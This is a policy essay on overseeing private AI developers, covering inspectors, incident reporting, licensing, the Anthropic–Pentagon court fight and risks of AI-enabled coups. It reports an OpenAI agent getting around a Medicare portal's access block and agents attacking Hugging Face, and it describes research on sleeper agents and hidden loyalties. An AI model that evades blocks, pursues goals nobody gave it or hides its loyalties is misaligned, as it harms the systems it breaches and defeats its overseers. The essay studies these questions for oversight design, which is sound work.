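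Congressional committee chairs have an interest in keeping jurisdiction over AI because voters care about it. They also have a reasonable case, since AI affects fields their staff already know, such as banking, defence and health. But because they share responsibility for AI, no single committee is responsible for knowing what happens inside the developers. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy avoided that problem largely because it had exclusive jurisdiction. Giving a new committee the same power over AI would require today's chairs to give up their own, which they do not want to do. A new committee that could only hold hearings would add little to what existing committees can already do.

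Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer as their leader on 1 December, and he had not said whether he supported a new Senate committee. House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess incidents quickly through its members' contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies. A caucus has no subpoena power, so it will depend on what those contacts choose to tell it. AP reported on 4 December that lawmakers had not settled whether to create the Senate committee or whether federal rules should override state laws.

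## Which mechanisms could be applied to private AI developers?

Any committee or agency that oversees private AI developers will need ways to learn what they are doing and to change it. Seven mechanisms could be adapted from the institutions that states built to oversee armies, nuclear reactors, secret services and contractors. Each would need changes, because AI developers differ from those organisations, especially armies, in several important ways.

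### How an AI developer differs from an army

An army depends on parliament for money and its officers must follow lawful orders, but a frontier AI developer is funded by investors and mostly private customers, and no minister can give its engineers orders. Congress punished the Federal Trade Commission in 1979 by cutting its budget, but it does not set the budgets of OpenAI or Google.

Because there are several AI developers, a state has some choice of supplier, which it rarely has with armies, and an overseer can compare one company's safeguards with another's. But each company has a reason to resist any rule that slows it down and spares its rivals, so companies will probably accept a mechanism more readily if it binds all of them.

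Unlike soldiers, who can be punished for desertion, AI researchers can resign and join a competitor, which gives them bargaining power. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* suggests that they use it to draw red lines around certain uses of their work and enforce them with boycotts. But the freedom to leave can also weaken oversight, because the most worried employees may go first, and those who stay may see less to complain about.

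Models are much easier to copy than weapons. An inspector can count warheads, but a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves, are computer files that a thief can copy without removing the originals. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) warn in *AI Emergency Preparedness* that the theft or leak of a powerful model's weights could seriously weaken the government's ability to respond to an emergency.

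Companies also have rights that armies lack. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Marshall v. Barlow's* that federal safety inspectors need a warrant if a business refuses them entry. The court exempts a few closely regulated trades, such as mining and gun dealing. To allow inspections of AI developers without a warrant, Congress would probably have to persuade judges that AI development belongs among these trades. Some federal appeals courts have treated computer code as speech, which could make it harder to require approval before a developer publishes a model.

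AI capabilities change within months. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) notes that OpenAI rated the cyber risk of GPT-4o, its leading model in the summer of 2024, as "low". By September 2026, OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" on a revised scale. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks.

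Finally, the officers who rearmed Weimar Germany did so deliberately, whereas no manager at OpenAI ordered its agents to attack Hugging Face. The threat of a fine can influence the company but not the model. An overseer therefore has to make the company monitor its own models closely, as well as tell the truth about them.

### Resident inspectors and auditors

Placing a resident government inspector at an AI developer would require a law giving the inspector access to the company's offices, logs and meetings at any hour. Much like a resident inspector at a nuclear reactor, the inspector would attend the meetings where managers decide which training runs to start, read alerts from monitoring tools, and check whether staff had fixed known faults. An inspector at OpenAI on 27 June 2026 could have questioned the advice to continue the run that later attacked Hugging Face.

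Wasil and colleagues recommended such inspectors in 2024, with privileged access to security information. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes full-time auditors at selected high-risk organisations to check that nobody there is doing restricted research. AI systems would also screen code, experiment logs and documents, and report only information relevant to compliance, so that inspectors don't see trade secrets. The inspectors would have to make sure that the screening happened every time, that the screening AI couldn't be manipulated, and that it wasn't sabotaging the check.

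Inspection works at reactors largely because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has detailed engineering standards and can order a shutdown. AI has few such standards, so an inspector could see everything and still be unable to tell which run was unsafe. The most likely failure is therefore a repeat of Davis-Besse. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that governments could inspect data centres now, but that visits take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

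Private auditors could supply some of the missing expertise. Brundage and colleagues want outside experts to verify developers' safety and security claims. These experts would use confidential information and also cover models that a company uses only internally. The proposal has four levels of assurance. Level 1 matches the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company says. Brundage and colleagues recommend that the most advanced developers soon move to level 2, where auditors get more internal access and examine the whole company. At level 4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, using surprise inspections and destructive tests on samples of its hardware. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, so every audit still depends partly on the company's honesty.

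To keep auditors independent, the same proposal would make them disclose financial ties, stop companies from shopping for a lenient firm, and impose a waiting period on people who move between developers and auditors. A non-profit body with government-approved standards would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. These rules are much stricter than the White House accord, under which developers choose their own auditors. They would also shrink the pool of candidates. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that few people have experience of both AI and auditing.

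Anthropic and OpenAI have taken a step towards inspection by promising to accept embedded evaluators, but a company can remove evaluators it has invited, which it could not do with inspectors. The James Madison Institute's objection to regulatory choke points applies to inspectors who can stop work, but much less to those who can only report what they find.

### A duty to keep a committee informed

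The Atomic Energy Commission had to keep a congressional committee "fully and currently informed" about its work. A law could put the same duty on AI developers, or on an agency that already has access to their models. The reports would cover planned large training runs, new internal uses of the most capable models and serious incidents. Reports on training runs and new uses would be of little use unless they arrived before the developer decided to go ahead.

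The atomic committee was the only committee with jurisdiction, and it could object during a waiting period. An AI committee could keep the waiting period, but congressional committees have been unable to block actions on their own since 1983, so it could stop a developer only by getting a law passed or persuading an agency to act. Most of its influence would come from publicity and the developer's wish to avoid a worse law. The most likely failure is that it would have too few people who could understand the large amount of technical material it received. Forethought recommends restoring Congress's Office of Technology Assessment and bringing in technical experts through fellowships, which would help.

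The dispute between supporters of a joint committee, such as Chris Van Hollen, and opponents, such as Ted Cruz, does not settle what developers should have to tell such a committee.

### A commissioner for staff complaints

Wasil and colleagues describe a scenario in which a company's new model alarms some of its employees, who could warn the government but do not know whom to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. West Germany addressed this problem in its armed forces by creating a parliamentary commissioner whom soldiers could contact. A commissioner for AI developers would need the right to demand files and question managers, and a law that overrides confidentiality agreements and forbids reprisals.

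This design may suit AI better than ordinary whistleblower law. American law protects government employees who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* points out that this test may fit AI badly, because experts dispute what the risks are and when they will arrive. A German soldier can write to the commissioner about something as minor as a travel allowance, without having to prove any danger. An AI employee could similarly report that a manager had switched off a monitoring system, and let the commissioner decide whether it mattered.

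The German commissioner depends on a parliament that reads the reports and on soldiers who sign their complaints. Complaining is riskier at an AI company, where perhaps a dozen people know about a particular experiment and managers could easily guess who complained. Much of an employee's pay may also be in shares that the company controls. The most likely failure is therefore that employees won't report problems. Wasil and colleagues propose regular government interviews with developers' staff, as well as a hotline. Interviews could better protect employees who raise concerns, because managers cannot identify the source if everyone in a team has spoken to the same official.

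### Cleared outside directors

The government can require a foreign-owned defence contractor to appoint directors with security clearances because the company wants classified work. Those rules do not apply to most leading AI developers, which are American-owned. To require the same of them, the government would need a new law or a condition in its contracts. It would approve one or two cleared directors, who would sit on a small board committee responsible for the security of the model weights and for tests of dangerous abilities. These directors could receive intelligence about foreign spies that an ordinary board cannot see.

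A developer with plenty of private customers might do without the classified work. It is more likely that the directors would have too little power, as at Comsat, where the three directors appointed by the president were a minority with no special powers. Directors also owe duties to the company and get most of their information from its managers. Judging from Comsat's case, cleared directors would need their own staff, a duty to report certain facts to the government, and a veto over a short list of decisions.

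Forethought suggests compulsory outside audits and boards with several kinds of members, but for a government-led project. The founders of a private company would probably resist these measures, particularly at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes. A president who chose the directors could also use them for political ends, as the golden share in US Steel allows.

### Approval before training or release

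A licensing law would require developers to get permission before training or releasing certain models, and would let officials stop a model that turned out to be dangerous. Wasil and colleagues mention a bipartisan 2024 Senate framework that would have licensed systems above a computing-power threshold. The June 2026 executive order rules out compulsory licences. Opponents of licensing fear that politicians would abuse it.

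Designers can predict how a reactor should behave before it is built, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. A permit issued before training could therefore cover only the safeguards, such as how the developer isolates its agents and monitors them in real time. Approval before release can cover the finished model, but it comes too late to prevent earlier accidents inside the company.

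Ortega proposes that developers write a "national security case" before releasing a model to the public. The case would be a set of claims, each backed by evidence, that the model is not an unacceptable threat. One claim might be that the model cannot help a technically skilled person with no cybersecurity training to find and exploit flaws in realistic conditions. Ortega does not ask the government to approve the case, but a licensing agency could accept it as a licence application.

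A licensing agency would probably fail by becoming a formality. The court that approves American wiretaps hears only the government, and the agency would likewise hear mostly from the applicant, while customers and investors waited impatiently for an answer. To avoid this, it would need its own testers, nearly as good as the developer's.

### Contracts and computing supply

A government that buys AI services can attach conditions to its contracts, often without a new law. Brundage and colleagues recommend requiring audits in public procurement, with the strictest rules for health and defence, and requiring developers to hold explicit insurance against AI risks. Parliament had similar leverage over the East India Company in 1773 because the company badly needed a loan. A government has less leverage over a developer that earns most of its income elsewhere, because the developer can refuse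 the conditions and lose only one customer.

Controlling access to computing power puts more pressure on a developer. Training a leading model takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, which few companies make, and the data centres are too big to hide. By restricting chip sales, officials could slow a developer without entering its offices, though they would probably need new legislation to restrict sales inside the United States. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that a frequent model is nuclear inspection, which uses records of declared material, site visits, remote cameras and satellite images. Chips are harder to police than uranium because the same ones can train a dangerous model one week and answer a hospital's questions the next, so counting a company's chips shows its capacity but not how it is using them.

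This kind of pressure is most likely to fail by affecting people it was not aimed at, as when export rules barred some users of Fable 5 and Anthropic had to suspend all of them. Officials may also apply it without a published standard, since a buyer does not have to explain why it stopped buying.

### Divided authority over the weights

Encrypting a model's weights and giving the company and an outside body one key each would be the equivalent of Kennedy's coded locks on nuclear weapons. Nobody could then copy the weights out of a secure data centre, or run the model with its safeguards off, unless both agreed. The government would need hardware that enforces the rule, and either a law or the developer's consent.

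A nuclear weapon is almost always unused, so a lock rarely gets in the way. But a model runs on thousands of machines all day, and an outside keyholder who had to approve each use would soon approve everything. The second key therefore makes sense only for rare decisions. It also gives no protection once somebody has an unlocked copy, and it is incompatible with publishing a model's weights for anyone to download, as Meta and several Chinese companies have done.

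Wasil and colleagues want the government to ensure that developers protect their model weights before the models become powerful enough to need it. Forethought suggests requiring several people to authorise the use of autonomous weapons. By inference, the same rule could apply to a private company's model weights. Choosing which outsider must give authorisation would be contentious, because a defence ministry official in that role would limit the company's power but also gain some.

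### Reporting incidents

All seven mechanisms work better if the overseer learns quickly when something goes wrong. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Representative Greg Casar called for mandatory disclosure of security incidents and regular independent testing (The National, 2026).

Ortega describes such a rule in detail, borrowing from American practice in nuclear power, aviation and biological research. An incident is any event that weakens a claim in the developer's national security case, including near misses. The developer must tell a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. The agency can coordinate an emergency response and examine the model. It can then require every relevant developer, not only the one that had the incident, to fix the same weakness. But the scheme covers only models that a company has released to the public, so it would not cover the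 prototype that attacked Hugging Face. Ortega notes, however, that developers could also write national security cases for internal use.

Reporting rules must account for the fact that a company may be the only one that knows about a breach. Suppose outsiders would discover one in twenty hidden breaches, and the penalty when they do is 100. The expected penalty for hiding a breach is then 5, so a company that cares only about penalties will report it if the penalty for a reported breach is below 5. Treating companies harshly when they report breaches would discourage others from reporting theirs.

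In November 2026, Australia's government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of an OpenAI breach. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), one is to consider mandatory reporting with time limits, and another is to explore protections for developers that report promptly, including about near misses. These protections would resemble existing Australian limits on how agencies may use what companies tell them about cyberattacks.

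A law is due to go to Australia's parliament in 2027. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that a new regulator could punish companies that refuse independent checks or do not notify the government quickly, and that the AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks. The Australian Computer Society asked where the government would find people able to do them.

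### The Medicare portal

The breach that prompted this review began with an internal OpenAI test in which an agent without the usual public safeguards was assigned to research medical spending. On 18 June 2026, early on 19 June in Australia, the agent turned to a website that publishes statistics from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the site blocked its access to certain information and that it found a way around the block. It ran commands on the server without a password, read internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, and ministers called the impact minor.

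Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events after the breach, using almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the government released in November. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, up to 55 days after it happened. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, 29 days later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September.

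| Mechanism | Before OpenAI noticed (up to 55 days) | Before OpenAI told Australia (29 days) | Before the prime minister's office knew (9 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident inspectors | Perhaps, if they had insisted on live monitoring | Yes, if they could warn a foreign government | Yes, if they had a direct contact in Canberra |
| Duty to inform a committee | No | Perhaps, through the US Congress | No |
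| Commissioner for staff | No, because nobody knew | Only if an employee had complained | No |
| Cleared directors | Unlikely | Perhaps, if managers had told them | No |
| Approval before training | Perhaps, with live monitoring as a condition | No | No |
| Contracts and computing supply | Perhaps, with the same condition | Yes, with a deadline in the contract | Only if the contract had named a contact |
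| Divided authority over weights | Unlikely, because the test was authorised | No | No |
| Incident-reporting law | No, because the deadline starts at discovery | Yes, by about four weeks | Yes, with a staffed contact point |

These judgements are inferences, since none of the mechanisms was in place. The longest delay is also the hardest to shorten from outside. OpenAI found the breach only because it reviewed old test and training runs after the Hugging Face attack. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the company was using about 7,000 specialised processors to search some 50 petabytes of data, at a cost of more than half a million US dollars a day. No team of inspectors could read that much, so inspectors could only make sure that the company's own monitoring systems were working and question the staff who received the alerts.

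Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the inquiry that the company now monitors training runs in real time. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, this let it report a later breach in New South Wales within 48 hours. Although this is a single case and the company's own account, it suggests that live monitoring would have saved more time in June than any legal deadline.

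A deadline would have helped most in the 29 days between discovery and notice. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the delay to validating and investigating the facts. Under a 24-hour rule, OpenAI would have had to send what it knew by about 13 August. Kwon accepted that even partial information would have been better, and said OpenAI would welcome mandatory reporting. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email, so the threat of discovery did little to hurry the company.

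HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met Sam Altman during those weeks, about a week before the email arrived. It is unclear whether Altman knew of the breach. A legal duty to report would at least have made someone responsible for telling him before the meeting.

Australia caused most of the last delay itself. OpenAI had emailed a public inbox for security tips, and staff found the message almost 36 hours later, on Friday 11 September. They began to validate the flaw only on Monday. On Tuesday they confirmed it, marked the incident as low impact, and took the portal offline that evening. The hotline that Wasil and colleagues propose, with staff who can recognise an AI emergency, would probably have got the news to ministers sooner.

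Faster notice to an agency does not guarantee that the public finds out. On 18 September the security chief at Services Australia wrote in an email that he would ask OpenAI to agree that neither side would publish anything about the breach without the other's consent. The government announced the breach within a week, but the emails came out only because a senator, Fatima Payman, asked for them. A reporting law should therefore also set a deadline for telling parliament about each serious incident.

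### A supplier the state cannot replace

OpenAI apologised and is unlikely to face any penalty. According to HeadTopics, the Australian police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The government is now considering making it an offence to fail to take reasonable steps to stop a model from doing harm, so that a company could not excuse itself by saying that no human intended the harm. It is unclear whether a government would use such a law against a company it relies on.

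The obedience condition, *d* × *p* × *s* ≥ *b*, takes the chance of punishment, *p*, as given. A state that depends on its supplier will count its own losses first. The following extension is an inference and not part of Feaver's theory. Suppose that each unit of harm a penalty does to the supplier costs the state *k* units, and that the state gains *g* by showing that it enforces its rules. It will punish only if *g* is at least *k* × *s*, so the largest penalty it can credibly threaten is *g* ÷ *k*. If the state always imposes that penalty on a breach it detects, the condition becomes:

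**The supplier obeys when d × g ÷ k ≥ b**

With *b* = 10, as in the earlier examples, and *g* = 20, the results are:

| Harm to the state per unit of harm to the supplier (*k*) | Largest credible penalty | Detection needed (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 200 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 10 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 5 | No level is enough |

If a parliament wrote a penalty of 1,000 into law, the lower rows would not change, because the supplier knows that the state would not impose it.

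The choice of penalty affects *k*. Shutting down a model that hospitals and the army use every day would harm the state badly. Banning the company from training new models while the old ones keep running would do less harm, and regulators kept a similar restriction on Wells Fargo for seven years. Fines cost the state almost nothing, but Bot Mutiny quotes the AI researcher Toby Walsh saying in the *Guardian* that it is nearly impossible to fine such wealthy companies enough. He wants the people in charge to be criminally liable. Prosecuting an executive also has a low *k*, as long as the company can run without that person.

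The United States can lower *k* by keeping its systems able to switch between developers. Australia is less able to do this because nearly all the leading developers are foreign and, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) notes, its government wants them to invest in the country. Having several suppliers does not help if they all break the same rule, because the state cannot drop all of them.

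Who decides on the punishment also matters. A defence ministry that runs its networks on a developer's model will bear the whole loss if the developer stops work, while a separate regulator or court will bear little of it. The FBI could act against the operator of Rocky Flats partly because it did not need the plutonium parts the plant made.

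## Should the state take over the developers, and who would then check the state?

A government that depends on an AI developer will find it hard to punish the company. If the government owned the company, it could dismiss the managers and keep the models running, much as Britain kept an administration in India after taking over from the East India Company. But it would then control the most capable AI models as well as the army, the police and the secret services.

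### The case for state ownership

The strongest argument for a takeover is that elected civilians should decide on the use of force. Voters can remove a president, and legislators can question ministers, but neither can remove the owner of a company. If an army plans its operations with a private model, whoever sets that model's limits shares in military decisions without having been elected. The owner may be wiser than the president, but under Feaver's principle that civilians have the right to be wrong, that right belongs to the civilians whom voters chose.

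A state is accountable, at least in principle, to all its citizens, while a company is accountable to its customers and investors, and most of the people its models could harm are neither.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) that he expected the American government to take charge of the most advanced AI work by 2027 or 2028. He argued that no start-up could protect the resulting models from foreign spies or be trusted to control them.

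The state would also lose less by punishing a developer it owned, because it could replace the managers and keep the staff and equipment, as it can at a contractor-run laboratory.

### The case against it

A government that owned a model and wanted to use it would have a reason to overlook its faults, as the Department of Energy overlooked faults at its Rocky Flats nuclear weapons plant. Outsiders would also learn less, because the government could classify the incident reports and test results that developers now publish, and an employee who described a dangerous experiment to a journalist could go to prison.

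Some researchers would leave rather than work for the state, and many foreign researchers could not get a security clearance. If the government merged the developers, it could also no longer compare one company's safeguards with another's, or switch suppliers when one broke the rules.

The president could not order a takeover alone. In April 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled six to three that he had no authority to do so without Congress. Congress could pass a law to take over the AI developers, but the Constitution would require it to pay their owners, which would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

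Money and better working conditions could solve some of these problems, but not the problem of a single controller. The more control a president had over the developers, the fewer people could refuse to help that president misuse the developers.

### Arrangements short of a takeover

| Arrangement | What the government gains | What the company keeps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary contract | Use of a model on agreed terms | The right to refuse | The company may refuse when the government needs it most |
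| Order under the Defense Production Act | Priority over other customers | Ownership and its other business | Nobody has tested whether an order can change the model itself |
| Temporary operation | Command during an emergency | Ownership, and control afterwards | The government decides when the emergency ends |
| Contractor-run laboratory | Ownership and choice of programme | Hiring and technical methods | The government judges the safety of work it wants |

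The United States government ran the country's railways from December 1917 until March 1920, guaranteed the owners an income, and then gave the railways back. Returning an AI developer would be harder, because the government could keep a copy of its models.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to put defence orders first. The act clearly covers a factory that already makes the product the government wants, but it is much less clear that it covers an order to retrain a model without its safeguards, which would amount to making a different product.

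### One national project?

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended developing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental work, through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Supporters think a single project could pool scarce chips, guard its secrets better, and stop American companies from cutting corners to beat one another.

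Hadshar and Davidson examined these claims for Forethought in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) and were tentatively against merging the projects. A merger would end the race between American companies but might speed up the race with China. It would bring more government help with security but also create a more valuable target for spies. They thought it was clearer that a merger would concentrate power, because a single project would face fewer rivals and have more influence over the government meant to supervise it.

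A government project might also provoke other countries. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that China would not let the United States build a decisive weapon unopposed, and might sabotage the project. China could sabotage private developers too, but it would have a stronger reason to sabotage an openly military programme.

The case for a single project depends heavily on how large the security gain would be, which nobody has measured. A government could get some of that gain by setting security standards for several companies, and it could reverse the standards more easily than a merger.

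### Two uses that Anthropic would not allow

The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, tested how far a government can command a developer it does not own. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's main AI model, since 2024. Anthropic let them use it for foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but its terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons fire without human involvement.

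These two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the department used a deployed model, and could not change the model or switch it off. The department accepted the limits at first. It gave the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the department demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told the department that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI allowed forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, American agencies have bought phone location data from brokers without a warrant, and a capable model could combine such data into detailed records of people's lives. Amodei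 repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

An Anthropic executive then questioned Claude's use in a military operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that press articles in the court record identify the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Amodei told the department that the company did not object to that use, but officials had begun to doubt whether they could rely on Claude.

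### The designations of February and March 2026

On 24 February the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company endangers national security and the second that national security depends on it.

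Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defence. OpenAI announced its own deal with the department at about the same time.

On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. One, from 2010, concerns sabotage by "an adversary". The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, concerns risks from "any person". Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract, gave the government's reasons for using the 2010 law in a four-page memorandum. The day after Hegseth signed, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

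Anthropic told the court that the measures, if fully enforced, could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. By that estimate, the executive was threatening the company, over contract terms and public criticism, with a loss thousands of times larger than the maximum fine for a violation of California's AI safety law.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in California and in Washington on 9 March. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in California suspended Trump's and Hegseth's orders and the designation under the 2010 law. She left the department free to stop buying Claude and choose another supplier.

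The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge under the 2018 law. On 8 April it refused to suspend that designation while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges were unwilling to manage the military's AI purchases during an active conflict to spare one company a "relatively contained" financial risk. They did agree to hear the case quickly. According to Foretek's *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (2026), the department reaffirmed the designation on 3 June.

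In her final judgment on 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She held that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that the 2010 law covers hidden sabotage, not open disagreement about contract terms. Hegseth's lawyers conceded that no law supported his ban on all business with Anthropic.

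By then the government had also dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation. It argued instead that the company might secretly "poison" a later version. Lin answered that the department tests every new version and decides whether to deploy it.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation, two to one. The 2018 law covers the risk that someone will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority considered it manipulation to train Claude to refuse certain tasks, whatever the motive. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the opinion, accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions". But according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, he thought the department could reasonably fear that a defence system running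 on Claude might "fail to engage".

The majority's evidence did not fully support its conclusion. Claude had refused some requests from government users, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that Anthropic later resolved those problems. The one case that Lin's judgment describes involved staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, who were using the ordinary commercial version of Claude.

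The department did not soften its position in September. After the ruling, Michael said soldiers would sleep better knowing that no private company could "insert their opinions in the chain of command".

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request and warned that the ruling would let any administration punish companies that fall out of favour, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. On 18 November, the government asked the court to refuse, arguing that the case raised no question of broad legal importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), drawing on only three earlier cases, predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed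 Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

### What the courts decided

| Question | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the government exclude Anthropic? | Mainly for its public criticism | For refusing an essential contract term |
| Did Anthropic get fair notice? | No | Yes, promptly after the decision |
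| Can openly restricting a model make its supplier a risk? | No, under the 2010 law | Yes, under the 2018 law |
| What is the practical result? | The orders to all agencies and the ban on unrelated business are unlawful | The department can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it |

The two courts applied different laws, so both can be right about what "supply chain risk" means. Their accounts of the government's motive are harder to reconcile.

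Neither court decided whether the two contested uses are lawful, or whether the president can force a company to train a model without safeguards. Lin did not rule on Anthropic's claim that officials had discriminated against its viewpoint. She rejected its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, because the company had not shown this clearly enough.

### Who should set the limits?

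The department's legal argument is that a buyer may insist on a product that works for every lawful purpose, and that judges should defer to the military on security risks. Its democratic argument is that the president and the public, not "unelected tech executives", decide how the country fights. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objects to a critical supplier keeping control over lawful military uses. The best evidence for this view is Michael's statement that Anthropic wanted officers to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits, which no army should have to do during an operation.

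Anthropic argues that the 2018 law is about sabotage and that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, a phrase from its petition quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In making the company's democratic argument, Amodei agreed with the department that it, "not private companies, makes military decisions". But he also argued that a company may decline to supply a tool for uses that could undermine democracy or that the tool cannot perform safely, and may tell the public why.

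Anthropic did not have a veto over national defence, because the department could buy from others. Hegseth told the company that he had many other suppliers. He could have ended the contract, and Amodei had offered to help the department switch. The department's argument would be much stronger if every capable developer imposed the same limits.

But a company's terms are also a weak protection for the public. Anthropic chose them, could drop them, and cannot see whether the department follows them. Congress could settle the question by legislating limits on AI surveillance of Americans and on autonomous weapons. The department would then have to obey those limits whichever model it used, since "all lawful uses" excludes anything Congress has banned. In 2023 the Pentagon issued a directive requiring human judgment over the use of force, but a defense secretary can replace a directive without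 asking Congress.

### How AI could make a coup easier

Courts and legislatures control a government through people who can be questioned, sued or punished. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for Forethought, considers what could happen if leaders needed far fewer of those people. The report covers illegal seizures of power by elected leaders as well as by soldiers.

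A coup has always needed many people to cooperate. In Seoul in 2024, soldiers' reluctance to use force helped parliament to meet. If AI systems could fight, police the streets and run ministries, a leader could use systems that obeyed no one else in place of people who might refuse.

The next danger is hidden loyalty. A developer's managers, or someone who had broken into its systems, could train a model to secretly serve them. The model would pass its tests, and the army would deploy it without knowing whom it obeyed. If models helped train their successors, they could pass the loyalty on.

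A small group might also get exclusive access to a very capable model. If AI automated most AI research, one project could move far ahead of the others. Its leaders would then have the equivalent of thousands of expert strategists, hackers and propagandists before anyone else had comparable help.

The more people a plot needs, the less likely it is that all of them will agree to take part. If each person independently has a 90 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance that all n people agree is 0.9ⁿ. This calculation is not in the report.

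| People the plot needs | Chance that all cooperate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5% |
| 20 | 12% |
| 5 | 59% |

Officers watch one another rather than deciding independently, and they tend to join the side they expect to win, so large plots succeed more often than the first row suggests. A smaller group is easier to choose carefully and keep quiet, which makes small plots more dangerous too.

### Testing the premises

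The claim that AI could replace soldiers is mostly about the future, because today's AI cannot clear a parliament building or hold a street. But it can already do much of the work of analysts who decide whom the state should watch, so the number of people needed for surveillance may fall long before the number needed for a coup.

AI systems are also unreliable, which makes them risky to use in a plot to seize power. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face pursued an aim that nobody had given them, and a plotter would have reason to fear that other agents would do the same. This protection is temporary, because developers are working hard to make their models follow instructions, and more obedient models would also be more useful to a plotter.

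There is some experimental evidence for hidden loyalties. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. Switching on a date is much simpler than staying loyal to one person through months of unpredictable events, but the experiment shows that a model can hide a behaviour it was trained to have.

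Auditors can sometimes find such habits. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model with a secret aim. The three teams that could examine its internal workings and training data found the aim. The fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, failed. An overseer looking for hidden loyalties would therefore need similar access, but a real conspirator would probably destroy or falsify the training records.

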